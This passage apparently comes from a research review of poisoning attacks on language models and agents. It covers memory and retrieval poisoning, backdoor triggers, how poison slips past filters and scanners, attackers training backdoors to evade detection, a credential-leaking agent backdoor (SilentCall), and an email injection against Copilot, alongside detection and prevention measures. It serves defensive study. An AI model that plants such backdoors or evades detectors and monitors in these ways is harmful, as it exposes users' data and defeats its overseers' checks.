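Ordinary requests mixed in with the attack can also make it less successful. When researchers increased their number from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another. On a shopping task, it hardly changed.

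*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested MINJA on a hospital agent, first with an empty memory and then with six ordinary records stored. The success rate fell much more steeply than in the original study, from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% with a small Llama model. Two of the six records concerned the same patient as the attack, whereas the ordinary requests in the original study were unrelated to the victim. As with documents, a few legitimate records on the same subject seem to protect better than many on other subjects.

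However, the re-test was small, with one pair of patients and two attack requests per trial, compared with 15 in the original study. It also ranked records by how many characters differ between two requests instead of by meaning, which favours legitimate records containing the same patient number.

### Memory in current assistants

Consumer assistants mostly save short notes about a user's preferences and circumstances, and attackers can poison these too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that an attack got both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save the intended false memory in 24 of 25 attempts.

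After a memory was saved, its effect depended on what the user asked next. In tests where the memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, the whole attack, including saving the memory, succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, if the next request was on a closely related subject. If the subject was distant, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. When the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, the attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for closely related requests and 0% to 5% for distant ones. The most effective memories looked like useful context, such as a user's preference or a requirement of the job.

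The design of the memory system also affects how vulnerable an agent is. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison affected every memory system it tested, but to very different degrees. One system, Mem0, stored the poison in only 61% of attempts, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some of the detail. The poison sometimes spread from the original memory into others. Several copies can make a malicious instruction look like an established rule, and anyone cleaning up has to find every copy.

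Simple memory maintenance, such as discarding duplicates, would defeat some published attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, delivered through malicious web pages, for needing the agent to store the same text hundreds of times.

### Poisoning labels instead of documents

An attacker can also change how a system ranks an item without changing the item's main text. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) tested this in *Poison-RAG* on a film recommender that compares descriptions of films with a profile of each user's taste. The attacker could see the recommendations and change tags across the catalogue, but could not change the films' titles or genres. The attacker tried to lower the ranking of popular films and raise that of obscure ones.

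Pushing films down worked, but the effect was modest in the basic system. Changing one tag per film reduced a score of how strongly recommendations leaned towards popular films by 2% or 6%, depending on how the system built user profiles. The tags had to suit each film, because when the attacker drew tags for every film from one common pool, the score rose by about half or more instead of falling as the attacker wanted.

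Attempts to promote obscure films mostly failed, and the films' share of recommendations fell. One likely reason is that a film has to beat nearly every other film to enter a list, but drops out as soon as its description fits the user's profile slightly less well. The dataset had only 365 users and 3,079 films, so the sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere.

About 70% of the films had no tags at first. With generated descriptions and tags in place, changing one tag per film reduced the lean towards popular films by 32% or 38%, far more than it did without them. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that generating this text offers a partial defence. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) found that small changes to the wording of item descriptions can also shift recommendations.

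An attacker could use the same method against a document store. Someone who can't add documents but can edit the labels on a legitimate one might still push it out of the top five results.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Poisoned documents and agent memories take effect much sooner than poisoned training data. A page planted for pretraining has no effect until a developer has crawled it, trained a model on it and released the model. A passage planted for retrieval can change an answer as soon as the system indexes it, and a planted memory can affect the agent's next task.

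Poisoning of retrieved documents or agent memory is also easier to trace than poisoning of training data. If the system logs which passages it retrieved for each question, an investigator has perhaps five texts to examine instead of billions. The log should keep the text of each passage as well as its address, because an attacker may have changed the page back before anyone looks. Removing the planted record stops it from influencing new answers. Restoring an earlier copy of the model would not help, because the model's parameters never changed.

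*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button for reporting wrong answers and a program that then searches the store for the texts responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to narrow the search to the exact characters within a passage that best explain the answer, using the logged passages and their scores. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) reports that another tracing method, RAGOrigin, remained effective even when the attacker had deleted every correct passage on the subject. RAGOrigin can also check whether the model gives the same wrong answer without the suspect texts, which would mean the mistake came from the model itself.

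These methods start from a report that an answer was wrong, and attackers can file reports too. *Who Taught the Lie?* warns that a false report could get an honest document removed from the store. If that was the only document with the right answer, a planted passage would no longer have to compete with a correct one.

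## Can poisoning be detected before it does harm?

A defender can search the training data for poison before training a model on it, or search the finished model for a backdoor. The two tasks need different tools, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other. Fendley and colleagues measure how well an attack avoids each kind of detection separately, as "input stealthiness" for the poisoned data and "model stealthiness" for the poisoned model. A company that downloads a model rarely gets its training data, so it can usually search only the model.

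### Checks on training data

The simplest check is deduplication, which removes copies. It would stop an attacker who posted the same page thousands of times, but the attacker can use a language model to word every copy differently. When *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* ran planted comments through real curation filters, adding a deduplication step did not change how many survived.

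Outlier checks look for examples that differ from the rest. Some convert each example into a list of numbers, as a retriever does, and flag those that lie outside the main clusters. Others measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict, because an odd trigger or a burst of gibberish raises it. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that poisoned examples can evade such checks by looking statistically normal.

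In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poison looked more normal than the clean data. The researchers set a perplexity filter to flag at most 5% of clean examples, and it caught almost no poison:

| Dataset | Median perplexity of clean examples | Median perplexity of poisoned examples | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
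| FalseReject (harmless requests that sound unsafe) | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of examples at random would have done better. The researchers also tried flagging examples whose answers the model predicted badly after training on the poisoned data, but this failed too because the model predicted the poisoned answers unusually well. In two of the three datasets, practically every poisoned example ranked as less suspicious than every clean one. A defender who searched the bottom of the ranking would have found nearly all the poison, but gibberish poison would be at the top, and the defender doesn't know which kind to expect. Searching both ends would produce more false alarms.

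Source scoring rates a document by where it came from instead of what it contains. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests treating comments separately from the main text of a page, flagging sites that let anyone post, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what strangers have added. Neither study tested these ideas, which depend on good provenance records. A source's reputation is also an imperfect guide, because text from Chinese state media has spread beyond official sites.

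### Asking a model to read the data

A developer can also have a language model judge whether each example looks suspicious. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge in *Phantom Transfer*, along with a filter that looks for unusually frequent words. They tried both on a crude backdoor with an odd trigger word, and on subtle poison made of short, ordinary answers that don't mention a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, but push a model towards favouring it.

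| What the filter flagged | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crude backdoor examples | 100% | 100% |
| Clean examples (false alarms) | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Subtle poison, with no knowledge of the attack | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Subtle poison, with detailed knowledge of the attack | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Both filters flagged the subtle poison about as often as clean data, or less often. After the well-informed judge removed what it could from the pro-UK data, GPT-4.1 trained on the remainder named the UK in 56% of answers to questions about its favourite. When a random 10% of the data was removed instead, the figure was 50%.

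Unlike the 250-document backdoor, this attack would probably achieve little for a contributor who supplies a small part of a large dataset. The main experiments used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples, and further tests found that success depended on their share of the dataset, not their number.

Screening also did badly when a smaller share of the data was poisoned. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and most combinations of anomaly detectors and language-model judging found none of them. The best combination found fewer than half. Anthropic researchers showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

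Hu and colleagues explain why poison written as ordinary prose is hard to filter. Their rule-stating documents contain no chat formatting for a filter to look for, and those that use the file-path trigger contain no rare string either. The path and the command can each appear in honest technical writing, and the harm lies in the connection a model learns between them. A filter that discarded every page telling readers to download and run a script would also discard many genuine installation guides.

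### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

The largest model in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 poisoned ones were enough to plant the backdoor. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

| | In the dataset | Flagged |
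|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 225 |
| Clean documents | 259,999,750 | About 260,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need more than 4,300 hours, or about two working years.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *GradSentry* (2026) presents a filter for fine-tuning data that kept an average of 97.17% of examples in four datasets with no poison, the best result among the methods compared. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, which would wrongly flag over 7 million of 260 million documents. The filter kept more than 99% of examples in three of the datasets, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 8% of the fourth.

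False alarms are more manageable in fine-tuning data. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, a rate of 2.8% gives about 2,800 false alarms, which a small team could read.

A pretraining developer could skip the reading and delete everything the filter flags. In the example above, this would cost 0.1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned documents. Since 100 documents were too few to plant this backdoor, even a weaker filter might stop the attack. Getting from 250 to 100 requires a recall of only 60%, where recall is the share of the poison that the filter finds. If N is the number of poisoned documents in the data before filtering:

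Recall needed = 1 − 100/N

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

An attacker who expects a filter can therefore plant more poisoned documents. At the comment study's survival rates, 1,000 of them would require roughly 25,000 comments. Even for this backdoor, 100 poisoned documents is not a proven safe limit.

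Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, but their own results with the rare-character trigger suggest that a less thorough filter could still help. They trained the 4-billion-parameter agent once at each poison level and counted an attack as successful if any of 32 tries worked. Cutting the poison by 90%, from 0.1% to 0.01% of the corpus, lowered the attack success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. A real filter that removed 90% of the poison might help less, because it would remove the most conspicuous documents and leave the best-disguised ones.

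Even a filter with poor recall can reveal an attack. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to favour one particular person or organisation in narrow circumstances, and screened the training data for worrying examples. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest concern rating were poison. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three examples with that rating was. These numbers are small, but an investigator who has found one poisoned example can look for others with the same author, source or subject.

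### Questioning a finished model

The same study tested five ways of questioning the finished models, and none detected the hidden loyalty more than 3.3% of the time. Draganov and colleagues had more success with models that always showed the planted preference. When they used direct questions, a judge reported a problem in 100% of cases, but it also reported one in 30% of cases with a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

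*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for detecting models that poisoned data has corrupted on a whole type of task. With a threshold strict enough to flag none of 30 clean models, the method correctly identified the poisoned task in 27 models. With a looser threshold, it identified the task in as many as 72 but also flagged some clean models. An auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing how many of the models are poisoned.

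### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included.

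The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then looks for strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a manageable list of candidate triggers, each of which it places in front of some ordinary prompts and scores:

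Score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention here measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. A real trigger tends to lower attention, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the request. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible next tokens are, and it drops when a trigger forces one particular reply. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less likely. So a low total score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

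The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed replies, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers similar. To test for insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

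Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other strings above the trigger. It still did better than two other scanners on the fixed-reply models, although one of them had to be given the attacker's target phrase.

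Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. In a hypothetical library of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, even a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms while finding nine of the backdoored models.

Users can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact target, but it still relies on some assumptions about the behaviour. The researchers used different weights and final tests for fixed replies than for insecure code. Detecting a model that leaks a password or runs one harmful command would require another test, which the researchers say a user could add.

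The experiments also made memorisation easy, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Nobody has shown that the scanner works when only a tiny share of the training data is poisoned, as in the gibberish experiment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of memorisation in a fine-tuned model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Such a trigger has no fixed wording, so there may be no recurring string to find.

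The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because approximate triggers can also work. In Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In some larger models, the scanner found working triggers that looked nothing like the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off planted behaviour. But this may not hold for every backdoor. Near-miss triggers mostly failed in the Llama model poisoned by Souly and colleagues, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

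Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only through an online service cannot scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has tested it only on language models and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

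Later methods look for backdoors without relying on the model to leak its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it. The researchers then give both models a much broader set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ.

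Prompts related to the trigger often rank near the top, even if none contains it. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the top ten groups of prompts and random ordering scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger such as Harry Potter but less so for an obscure file path.

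In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Their best method translates the main changes in the parameters into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 test settings, a word that named the planted behaviour appeared in the top ten. For a model that steers conversations towards whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top.

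This gives an investigator a good lead, but it is not yet a detector. The score depends on the researchers knowing which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated words. All the test models also came from one 4-billion-parameter base model.

Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. Training a backdoored model to match the base model on ordinary prompts hid the planted behaviour from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Other changes to the model or its training hid it from methods that compare parameters. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

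Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same triggered prompts but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger as highly in these harmless models as in the poisoned ones. A high ranking is therefore evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a string, but an auditor still has to prompt the model with the string to find out whether it sets off bad behaviour.

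Both approaches need a trustworthy model to compare with. A company that fine-tuned a model itself may have kept the original. But if the poison entered during pretraining, the original is poisoned too, and comparing the two could miss a backdoor they share.

Other researchers try to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and worked backwards through the model's internals to find what would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger.

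### What live monitoring can see

Operators often watch for drift by comparing a system's recent inputs, answers or error rates with those from an earlier period. This can reveal availability poisoning or a change in a document store. It is a poor way to find a backdoor in a model whose parameters stay fixed, because the backdoor was already there when the operator recorded the earlier figures.

A working backdoor may also change the averages too little to be noticed. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets 2% of them wrong (all figures are invented). If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor works 90% of the time, it adds about 90 bad answers a day, raising the error rate from 2% to 2.009%. The daily count of errors would typically vary by about 140 by chance alone, so the extra 90 would not stand out.

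Many monitors look for answers the model is unsure of, and can therefore miss poisoned answers given with high confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger made fixed replies almost certain, so the attacker's answer could look more confident than a normal one. The effect was weaker for insecure code, which can take many forms.

Operators can also regularly ask a set of test questions with known answers. Repeating the questions won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. The method is much better suited to retrieval, where the documents behind an answer can change overnight. A company that regularly asks its assistant about warranties and payment details has a good chance of noticing when someone plants a false figure, if its questions cover that figure.

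Monitors that look inside the model while it works can do better because they examine each request separately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a simple classifier (a linear probe) used a model's internal activity to detect that a backdoor was about to act. It separated these cases from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance, without knowing the trigger. According to the paper, other models or backdoors trained to evade the probe might not show the same signs.

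*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers already had triggered prompts to study, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the triggered behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily stop the attack.

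False alarms are a problem even for accurate monitors. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier monitor that stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the invented service above would wrongly flag about 10,000 requests a day, along with the 100 triggered ones. It could send the flagged requests for another check, but blocking them all would annoy many customers.

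An operator can monitor an agent for the harmful action instead of the trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack in which an agent behaves normally until a chosen year, then sends out login credentials while doing its legitimate work. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the agent's visible replies never mentioned the leak. Standard tests missed the attack, but monitoring the agent's tool calls could catch it.

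A tool-call monitor might also catch a backdoor that misfires. When the trigger was missing, the agents Hu and colleagues built issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. That is too rare to affect an error rate, but easy to find by searching the command log. The search only finds a command after it has been issued, so to prevent the harm, the monitor has to hold each risky command until a person or another program has checked it.

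## Which preventive measures are recommended, and what supports them?

Because filters and scanners miss so much poison, defenders also try to keep it out of their data and to limit the harm a poisoned model can do. OWASP's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning lists ten measures, including recording the data's origin and attacking one's own system as a test. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also publishes, goes into more detail. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends this guidance to federal agencies, the defence industry and operators of critical infrastructure. NIST's catalogue (Vassilev et al., 2025) reviews research on defences, and MITRE ATLAS collects incidents and demonstrations.

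Researchers have tested little of this advice on poisoned language models. According to NIST, most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

Some of the advice also creates new opportunities for attack. OWASP suggests making models more robust through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. But NIST notes that most model-poisoning attacks target federated learning, because a compromised participant can send a malicious update. OWASP also recommends RAG to reduce false answers, but this adds a data store that defenders must protect.

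OWASP (2026) has since published a new list of the top ten risks. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth (LLM05), according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order. The lower rank is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk, because three-quarters of the weight came from a vote and a quarter from incidents in public vulnerability databases, which can't include undiscovered backdoors.

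### What a hash proves

If the hash, or fingerprint, of a downloaded file matches the published one, it is practically certain that the file hasn't changed since that hash was computed, but it could have been poisoned before then.

Suppose a supplier's page lists a pump's warranty as two years, and a company hashes the page on Sunday. On Monday somebody changes the warranty to ten years. A check on Tuesday fails, so the company keeps the false figure out of its index. If the company had first hashed the page on Tuesday, later checks would have accepted the false figure and rejected a correction.

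Hashes therefore work well against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, if whoever compiled the list hashed the content before the domain changed hands. They don't help with a bad edit timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, because the edit is already in the snapshot when anyone hashes it. They also don't help with recordings of an agent that obeyed an injected instruction, because the bad behavior is already in the recording.

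NSA acknowledges that hashes are of little use for a general web crawl. Nobody has an approved original of each page to compare with, and legitimate sites change their pages often.

A plain hash also fails if the attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature prevents this. The data's owner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the secret key.

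The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have each person who changes it sign the new version. Before a training run, the system should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed this exact data. That person may have missed the poison or planted it, or may be an attacker who stole the key.

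### Provenance records and frozen versions

Signatures are more useful when they're part of a recorded history. NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If somebody crops an image, for example, the cropped version is added as a new entry with a note of the change. An insider can still add poisoned data, but can't secretly rewrite the record of having done so. NSA acknowledges that organisations may sometimes need to delete old material, so few ledgers will be strictly append-only.

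An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and other components that went into a finished system. OWASP recommends tools for producing one. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site whose entries appear to match the mitigations in ATLAS, also includes the bill of materials among its defences. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with such a record can look up which of its models used that dataset.

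These records don't identify poison by themselves, and they may not show who wrote a piece of text. A record for a crawled page normally gives the page's address, so a stranger's comment would appear under the site that hosted it.

Freezing a dataset means saving a version that nobody can change and training only on that version. OWASP recommends doing this with version control, which also lets a team compare two versions and review only what is new. If a dataset of 100,000 examples gains 300 in a month, a person can read the 300. But any poison in the first frozen version will also be in every later one, so comparing versions will never reveal it.

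Freezing suits training data better than document stores, which companies keep largely because they want current answers. A company could wait a day or two before indexing new documents, though its answers would then be slightly out of date. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for Wikipedia snapshots. The NSA endorses this delay but warns that it depends on editors recognising malicious edits, and subtle ones may look valid to them.

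### Reviewing new sources

OWASP and NSA tell organisations to check data before they accept it. For a supplier's dataset, this means finding out who produced it, examining the contents and signing the version that passed. NSA suggests asking the supplier for a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. The certificate offers limited assurance, because an honest supplier could sign it for data with undiscovered poison.

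For web crawls, the NSA considers lists of trusted domains too arbitrary and recommends checking whether sites agree with each other. For example, a developer might accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

Requiring agreement between sites would stop somebody who controls only one, but anyone with a network of sites can easily manufacture agreement. A rule that rewards repetition would favour Pravda's articles, or widely copied text from Chinese state media, over a correct fact that only one specialist site has published. The rule also has to run before deduplication, which NSA recommends as well, because deduplication removes the copies that the rule counts.

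The NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Few can follow that advice completely, because nearly every language model they could buy or download was trained on web-crawled data.

### Diluting the poison

The NSA also recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. It cites another guide, OWASP's AI Exchange, as support, rather than an experiment.

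Experiments on language models have mostly contradicted the advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data barely weakened the attack, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it made the poison stronger. The NSA says the poisoned examples must be few for dilution to work, but 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Dilution works better in retrieval, where adding correct passages on the same question made planted passages much less likely to succeed.

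Another recommendation from NSA is to combine the answers of several different models, since poison may have reached only some of them. NIST describes versions of this with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. A poisoned example sits in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. If R models vote for the right answer and W for a wrong one, p poisoned examples can't make the wrong answer win as long as:

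p < (R − W) / 2

If 11 models vote nine to two for the right answer, the limit is 3.5 poisoned examples. Three could narrow the vote to six to five, but a fourth could reverse it.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attack with 250 poisoned documents, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. But in the gibberish experiment even 100 documents were too few, and 250 spread evenly across 11 parts come to only about 23 per model. Splitting the data might therefore work better than the guarantee suggests. However, the attacker could respond by planting 11 times as many documents, and the developer would have 11 models, each trained on only a fraction of the data. The defences NIST describes are also mainly for classifiers, and voting is harder when the answer is a paragraph or a computer program.

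### Who can write to the store

Almost every published attack on document stores and agent memory starts with the attacker getting text into the store, so restricting who can add text is an obvious precaution. PromptRiskDB recommends restricting access to models as well as data, with access controls on organisations' internal model collections and limits on who can reach the models in use.

Organisations often leave their software registries open to outsiders. MITRE ATLAS describes a 2023 investigation by Trend Micro, a security company, which found more than 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents as well as read them. The registries contained over 1,000 different AI models, which an attacker could have replaced with altered copies.

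Even when a retrieval store is configured correctly, more people may be able to add content to it than its administrator realises. In 2024 the security company Zenity tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that added incoming emails to its retrieval store. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent an email designed to come up when an employee searched for a supplier's bank details. Copilot then gave the employee the attacker's account number, and instructions hidden in the email made it cite the message as a trustworthy source. The researchers had no permission to edit the store, but anyone who could email an employee could add content to it.

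A defender has to list every route by which text enters the store, including mail, support tickets, chat channels and pages the system fetches automatically. It may be safer to keep text from strangers in a separate index and answer questions about payments only from documents a named person has approved. Agent memory needs similar separation between users, since the memory attack by Dong and colleagues relied on all users sharing one memory.

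Write-access controls can't stop people who are supposed to have access. An employee may deliberately add a false document, or unknowingly copy a poisoned page from a supplier.

### Vetting a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model first needs to know who published it. In 2023 a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations. According to MITRE ATLAS, employees of those organisations mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join. The researcher could then replace any model they uploaded. A familiar name on a sharing site is therefore weak evidence of who published a model, and a signature that the developer publishes on its own website would be better.

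The file also needs a scan for malicious code, but scanners can fail. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded them. The site's scanner, Picklescan, missed them because it had to read a whole file to check it. These files were broken, but their malicious code ran before the break caused reading to fail. MITRE ATLAS reports that Hugging Face removed the models and updated the scanner, but that other malicious pickle files may still get past it.

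Safer file formats remove much of this danger, but they don't remove backdoors. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* points out that a backdoor can also be in the structure of a model saved in one of these formats.

For the model's behaviour, NSA relies on the supplier's assurances about its training data, but customers cannot easily check these assurances. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem". An attacker may control the training code, and methods for verifying ordinary programs work poorly on training because it involves randomness. NIST also cites a result that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from naturally occurring features in data without making assumptions about the attack.

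### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues argue that controlling the agent's actions is the more practical defence, since nobody can guarantee clean data. A defender may not know the trigger or how the poison got in, but the agent has to issue a command before it can do this kind of harm, and the system can intervene at that point. They find this especially attractive for triggers such as ordinary file paths, which a defender can't strip from users' requests without making the agent useless.

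OWASP takes a similar position in its 2026 list. It moved "excessive agency", meaning that a model can do more than its job requires, from sixth place to third. In a passage quoted by Invicti, OWASP advises, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In September OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce limits while an agent is running.

HackerDNA summarises the OWASP list's three causes of excessive agency: tools with unnecessary functions, accounts with unnecessary permissions, and irreversible actions without human approval. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent that only needs to read documents shouldn't have a tool that can also delete them, and one that only reads a database shouldn't log in with an account that can change it. This limits the damage from a backdoor because the agent can't leak a password or delete a file that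 it can't reach.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's commands from affecting anything outside it. The command that Hu and colleagues planted would fail in a sandbox without internet access, because it has to download the attacker's script. Many coding agents need to download software, so an operator might instead allow connections only to a short list of approved sites. The attack then fails unless the attacker can put the script on one of those sites.

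The agent can also ask a person before it runs a risky command. This safeguard is probably weakest for requests to set up software or machines, where the file-path backdoor was most effective, because users who make these requests expect to see commands that download and run something.

Even a careful reviewer will eventually miss one. If the agent issues the planted command with probability s each time it meets the trigger, and the reviewer misses a fraction m of such commands, the chance that at least one runs in n encounters is:

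1 − (1 − s × m)^n

The attacker's script has a 65% chance of running at least once in 20 encounters, given the largest agent's single-try rate of 50.9% and a miss rate of 10%, which is assumed for illustration. Blocking the connection does not become less effective over repeated encounters in this way.

Automatic screening replaces the human reviewer with a program that checks each command before it runs. The program doesn't get tired, but like the reviewer, it can't easily tell whether a command is malicious when legitimate installation guides use the same command.

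The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Checking for this combination is a popular design measure, and HackerDNA says that removing any one of the three closes the most harmful path for prompt injection. But a backdoored model doesn't need untrusted content while it runs, because the user's own request can contain the trigger. Of the three restrictions, only the limits on private data and outside communication are reliable against poisoned training data.

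Hu and colleagues argue for these controls but didn't test them. Their backdoor is also a favorable case, because it always ends in the same conspicuous command. They say a harder case would be a coding agent that writes subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. Every command it runs might be harmless, and the developer would carry the flawed code out of the sandbox. Controls on actions also don't stop a model from giving a false drug dose or a slanted answer, which causes harm when somebody believes it.

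### How well supported each measure is

In this table, "experimental" means that somebody has tested the measure itself. Experiments that only show that an attack works are a reason to want a defence, but they aren't evidence that a particular defence works.

| Measure | Entry point covered | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of listed files | Web files that change after someone lists them | Poison already there when someone made the hash | Experimental for detecting changes, on image datasets |
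| Signatures and append-only ledgers | Stored training data and documents | Poison that an authorised person signs; stolen keys | Expert judgment |
| Bill of materials | Datasets and models from suppliers | Poison that nobody has reported | Expert judgment |
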